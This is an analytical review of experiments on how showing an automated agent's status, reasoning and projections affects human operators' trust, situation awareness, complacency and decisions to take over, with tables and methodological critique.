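Boyce and colleagues tested displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robot that accompanies infantry. Forty-five students, in three groups of 15, watched the robot's icon move along a fixed route and answered questions about it. The first group saw only the robot's current status, shown by coloured icons for its battery, mechanical condition, sensors and communications. The second group also saw why that status changed, through coloured zones that marked hazards and advantages along the route, such as rough ground or a clear radio signal. The third group saw all of this plus a second set of icons predicting the robot's status at the end of the route, and shading that marked some zones as uncertain.

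| Display | Trust before (out of 77) | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, reasoning, projection and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasoning without projections. The pattern of change differed significantly across the groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. Before anyone watched the robot, the groups' trust scores already differed by up to 7 points, twice the largest change during the experiment. On a second trust questionnaire, the change in trust did not differ significantly between groups. These results are weak evidence that projections reduce trust.

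Students who saw projections also showed no better awareness of the situation than those who saw only status and reasoning. However, none of the eight awareness questions was about the future, so a forecast of the robot's battery level couldn't help anyone answer them. The questions covered topics such as which resources were currently in good condition, which hazard the robot had last passed through, and why its resources had fallen.

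The display's design may also have been a problem, because the icons for predicted status closely resembled those for current status. When Boyce and colleagues asked the students which parts of the interface they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 in the projection group named the current-status icons and nobody named the predicted ones. The researchers suggest making the two sets of icons look less alike. The students also had no decisions to make, so they had little reason to look ahead.

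An experiment with 15 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change to a display. Boyce and colleagues describe their results as better suited to a pilot study. Bhaskara reports that a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) did find better situation awareness when a display included the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

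### Forecasting the world and forecasting the agent

Whether a projection helps or harms may depend on its form. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared six displays in an online game with 180 players, 30 per display. Players defended cities by shooting down missiles. About 30% of the missiles were heading elsewhere and could be ignored. Moving clouds hid part of the screen.

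The researchers designed two displays for each SAT level. The descriptive display gave players information for their own decision, and the prescriptive display guided them towards a particular choice. The table shows how players performed with each display when they aimed by hand, compared with their performance without any help.

| Display | Level and form | Change in share of threats hit | Change in share of hits that were threats |
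|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1, prescriptive | −1 point | −1 point |
| Numbers showing each target's priority | 1, descriptive | +4 | +5 |
| Squares highlighting the most urgent targets | 2, prescriptive | +7 | +1 |
| Lines showing the missiles' paths | 2, descriptive | +3 | +5 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | 3, prescriptive | −9 | −1 |
| Graph of the team's performance and its trend | 3, descriptive | 0 | +2 |

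The display of the agent's plan was the worst for hitting threats, and significantly worse than four of the other five. But projections do not always distract people in a fast task. The missile paths are also a projection, since they show where each missile will land, and they improved both scores. Daronnat and colleagues classed them as level 2 because they explain why the agent aims at certain targets. The results therefore suggest that the effect of a projection depends on whether it forecasts the world or the agent. A player who is aiming by hand needs to know which missiles will hit a city, and has less use for the order in which an agent would shoot at them.

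The plan display had a different effect when an aiming agent was also present. Players could let this agent aim or take control themselves, and they took control less often when they could see its plan than with three of the other displays. Players who saw its plan also reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the threat shapes. Relying on the agent more could have been a mistake, because it made the wrong decision 20% of the time. But players generally scored higher with its help, so leaving it in control was often sensible.

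Descriptive displays did better overall. The priority numbers improved the accuracy of players' shots significantly more than the threat shapes did, and players hit significantly more threats with the performance graph than with the agent's plan. The results were mixed at level 2. But each combination of level and form had only one display, so a badly drawn one could make its whole category look worse than it is.

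Players' ratings of their workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the displays, even though their performance did. Designers who used only questionnaires would have had little reason to prefer one display to another.

### Complacency

Complacency is the habit of accepting what an agent does or recommends without checking it enough. In Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from an agent, RoboLeader, which recommended route changes. Some recommendations were wrong, and Wright treated accepting one of these as a sign of complacency. Rejecting a good recommendation could indicate too little trust. Participants also had to watch for targets around the convoy, which measured how much attention they had to spare.

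In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but none about the route RoboLeader recommended. Those who saw the agent's reasoning were less complacent than those who didn't. Their workload and response times did not increase, and they seemed to detect targets better. But when Wright added ambiguous information, complacency returned, participants made worse decisions, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

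In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing RoboLeader's reasoning now made little difference to their complacency, presumably because they could check its recommendations themselves. They rejected more recommendations than participants in the first experiment, whether or not they saw the reasoning. When the information was ambiguous, participants again made worse decisions, and they also decided faster. Some people who can't make sense of an explanation seem to stop trying and accept the advice.

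Wright varied the agent's reasoning, not its projection, but projections are often ambiguous in the same way. A delivery drone might tell its operator that the chance of loss is "1% or 11%, depending on the forecast". An operator who doesn't know which forecast to believe may simply approve the flight. The drone could reduce this risk by adding information the operator can act on, such as when the next forecast will arrive. The second experiment also suggests that operators should have independent information, such as the weather report itself, so that they can judge the drone's advice without relying on its own explanation.

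### Deciding when to take over

An operator who can take control from an agent has to predict where the agent will do badly. In Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, the researchers describe this situation as a Markov decision process with some additions. The human can take over at any step, which incurs a cost c, and then acts for h steps before the agent resumes. In a given state, taking over is worthwhile if:

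expected reward with a takeover − c > expected reward if the agent continues

An operator who overestimates the agent will intervene too rarely, and one who underestimates it will intervene unnecessarily and incur the penalty c. Few people could study an explanation of every state while a car is moving, so Menkes and colleagues show the operator a short set of video clips of the agent's behaviour beforehand.

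To choose the clips, they train a simple program to imitate the agent using only the recordings in a candidate set S. They then test how well it predicts the agent's actions in recordings it has not seen:

Score(S) = average of log P_S(a | s)

P_S(a | s) is the probability the imitator gives to the action a that the agent took in state s. The score would be about −0.11 if the imitator gave every action the agent took a probability of 0.9, and about −0.69 if it gave each a probability of 0.5. The assumption is that clips from which a program can learn the agent's habits will also teach them to a person. There are too many possible sets of clips to try, so a search program repeatedly combines parts of the best sets found so far.

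Menkes and colleagues tested the clips with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but followed a crude policy in the leftmost lane, using only one action, either speeding up or slowing down. Participants watched five clips from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose which scene in each pair they would take over in. Five of the pairs had a correct answer, because the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes. Participants who had watched the high-scoring set chose correctly more often (n = 160, p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

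The result suggests that operators can learn to anticipate an agent's mistakes before they start work, when studying its behaviour doesn't compete with other tasks. But participants had to take over in one scene of every pair, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would have intervened unnecessarily. It also had no group without clips, so it couldn't rule out that some of the difference came from the low-scoring clips misleading people rather than the better ones helping them.

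In a pilot study, when a set of clips included a collision, people tended to associate the agent with collisions and pay less attention to its speed and lane changes. An operator who saw the delivery drone go down in one of five clips might likewise overestimate its 5% chance of loss, unless the drone also displayed the probability.

### An experiment with Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified US Army pilots averaging about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots did four computer tasks at once: tracking a moving target, managing fuel, watching warning lights and answering radio calls. An automated system could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks in progress, projected it five seconds ahead, and offered help when the workload was too high.

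Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act. In the other two, the pilot saw only the switches for the automation. The researchers also varied whether the system asked for the pilot's consent or took over without it.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient, and reduced pilots' comprehension of the situation and their ability to project it. They recommend hiding such a panel by default. But their published averages support only part of this. The paper reverses the signs of the performance scores so that a higher number means a higher workload. With the original signs restored, and the two kinds of takeover combined, the averages are:

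| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension questions (out of 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection questions (out of 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Self-reported workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

All the differences except the one in self-reported workload were statistically significant. In the averages, comprehension was lower with the panel, as the paper concludes, but the other three measures were better with it, so either the averages or the conclusions must have the direction wrong. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the panel. The projection questions also covered things like how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with predicting what an agent will do.

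The panel had no significant overall effect on trust, but asking pilots for consent before the system took over a task did. The researchers used eye tracking to measure how much time pilots spent looking at tasks the system was handling, on the assumption that people check less on a system they trust. Pilots spent an average of about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task when they had given consent, and 26% when the system had taken over by itself. This suggests that, for an agent that reports its projections, the freedom to accept or refuse its plan may affect trust more than an extra display does.

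### Which effects recur

Bhaskara's review covers five studies, including Mercado's and several by Wright and colleagues. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of Wright's experiments, adding even more information made performance worse. Response times and self-reported workload did not seem to change. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent, and only one study measured situation awareness.

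A larger review, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical fields. It finds a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. This conclusion does not extend to people who only monitor an agent, which may help explain why projections helped the IMPACT students, who chose between plans, but not the Autonomous Squad Member students, who only watched. The review's results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the information fitted into the main display.

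The two reviews probably include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both also rely partly on studies that found no significant increase in workload, which in a small experiment can mean either that workload stayed the same or that there were too few participants to detect an increase. The slower responses that Stowers and colleagues reported in 2020 suggest that extra information sometimes burdens operators, even if they don't report it as workload.

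The best-supported effect of transparency is on performance. People who act on an agent's proposals tend to do better when they also see some of the reasons or expected results. The effect on trust is unpredictable, but studies of agents with different reliability should find different effects, because transparency should increase trust in a good agent and reduce it in a poor one.

The experiments also show little about long-term use. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with agents, found that most of the work concerned how teams divide and coordinate tasks, and that few studies looked at how teams improve over time. An operator who works with the same drone for a year could learn when its predictions fail, or could stop reading them, and sessions of an hour or two can't show which is more likely.

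### Participants, scripts and bundled information

Many participants were students or young people recruited online. The players in Daronnat's game were all between 18 and 34. Professional operators know more about the task, so they may get less from an explanation and notice sooner when one is wrong. MIRIAM's expert users, for example, preferred brief explanations, and Wright found that individual differences affected the results of the second experiment. Some researchers use more realistic conditions. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

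The participants also had little to lose. Boyce's students earned $15 an hour and Daronnat's players earned a fixed £5.50, however well they did. Trusting an agent usually involves some risk. Someone who would be responsible for a lost aircraft might check the agent's predictions more carefully than a student playing a game, or reject its advice more often to be safe.

The agents in these experiments were mostly simple simulations that behaved as the researchers had arranged. The Autonomous Squad Member followed a fixed route, so its designers knew its final status in advance. A real agent must calculate its projections from a model that may be wrong. For example, the delivery drone with the wrong wind model would report a 5% chance of loss when the true chance was 35%, and a more convincing display would make its operator more likely to approve the flight.

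Researchers could deliberately include bad projections to find out how people respond to them, but they would need to separate at least two kinds of failure. In one, the agent recommends a bad plan, but its projection can help the operator see the problem, for instance by showing a high risk of loss. In the other, the projection is wrong and makes the plan look safe, so the mistake is harder to notice. An experiment that mixed the two could find no average effect even if the display helped greatly in one case and did serious harm in the other.

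Many experiments also add several kinds of information at once. Boyce's third group saw projections and uncertainty together, so nobody can tell whether one of them helped and the other confused people. In the usual design, each display contains everything from the previous one plus something new. The last addition therefore always appears on the most crowded screen, so it may seem harmful only because people already had too much to read.

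A better design would test every combination. With two kinds of information, this requires four displays:

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection | Status and reasoning | Status, reasoning and uncertainty |
| With projection | Status, reasoning and projection | All four |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of the projection, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the uncertainty. The design would also show whether the two work better together, which seems likely for a drone, since "the parcel will arrive" and "there is a 5% chance that the drone will go down" lead to different decisions. Each added kind of information doubles the number of displays, so separating the agent's forecast of its own actions from its forecast of the world would require eight displays. Researchers could keep this manageable by having each participant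 use several displays in a random order, with enough practice on each.
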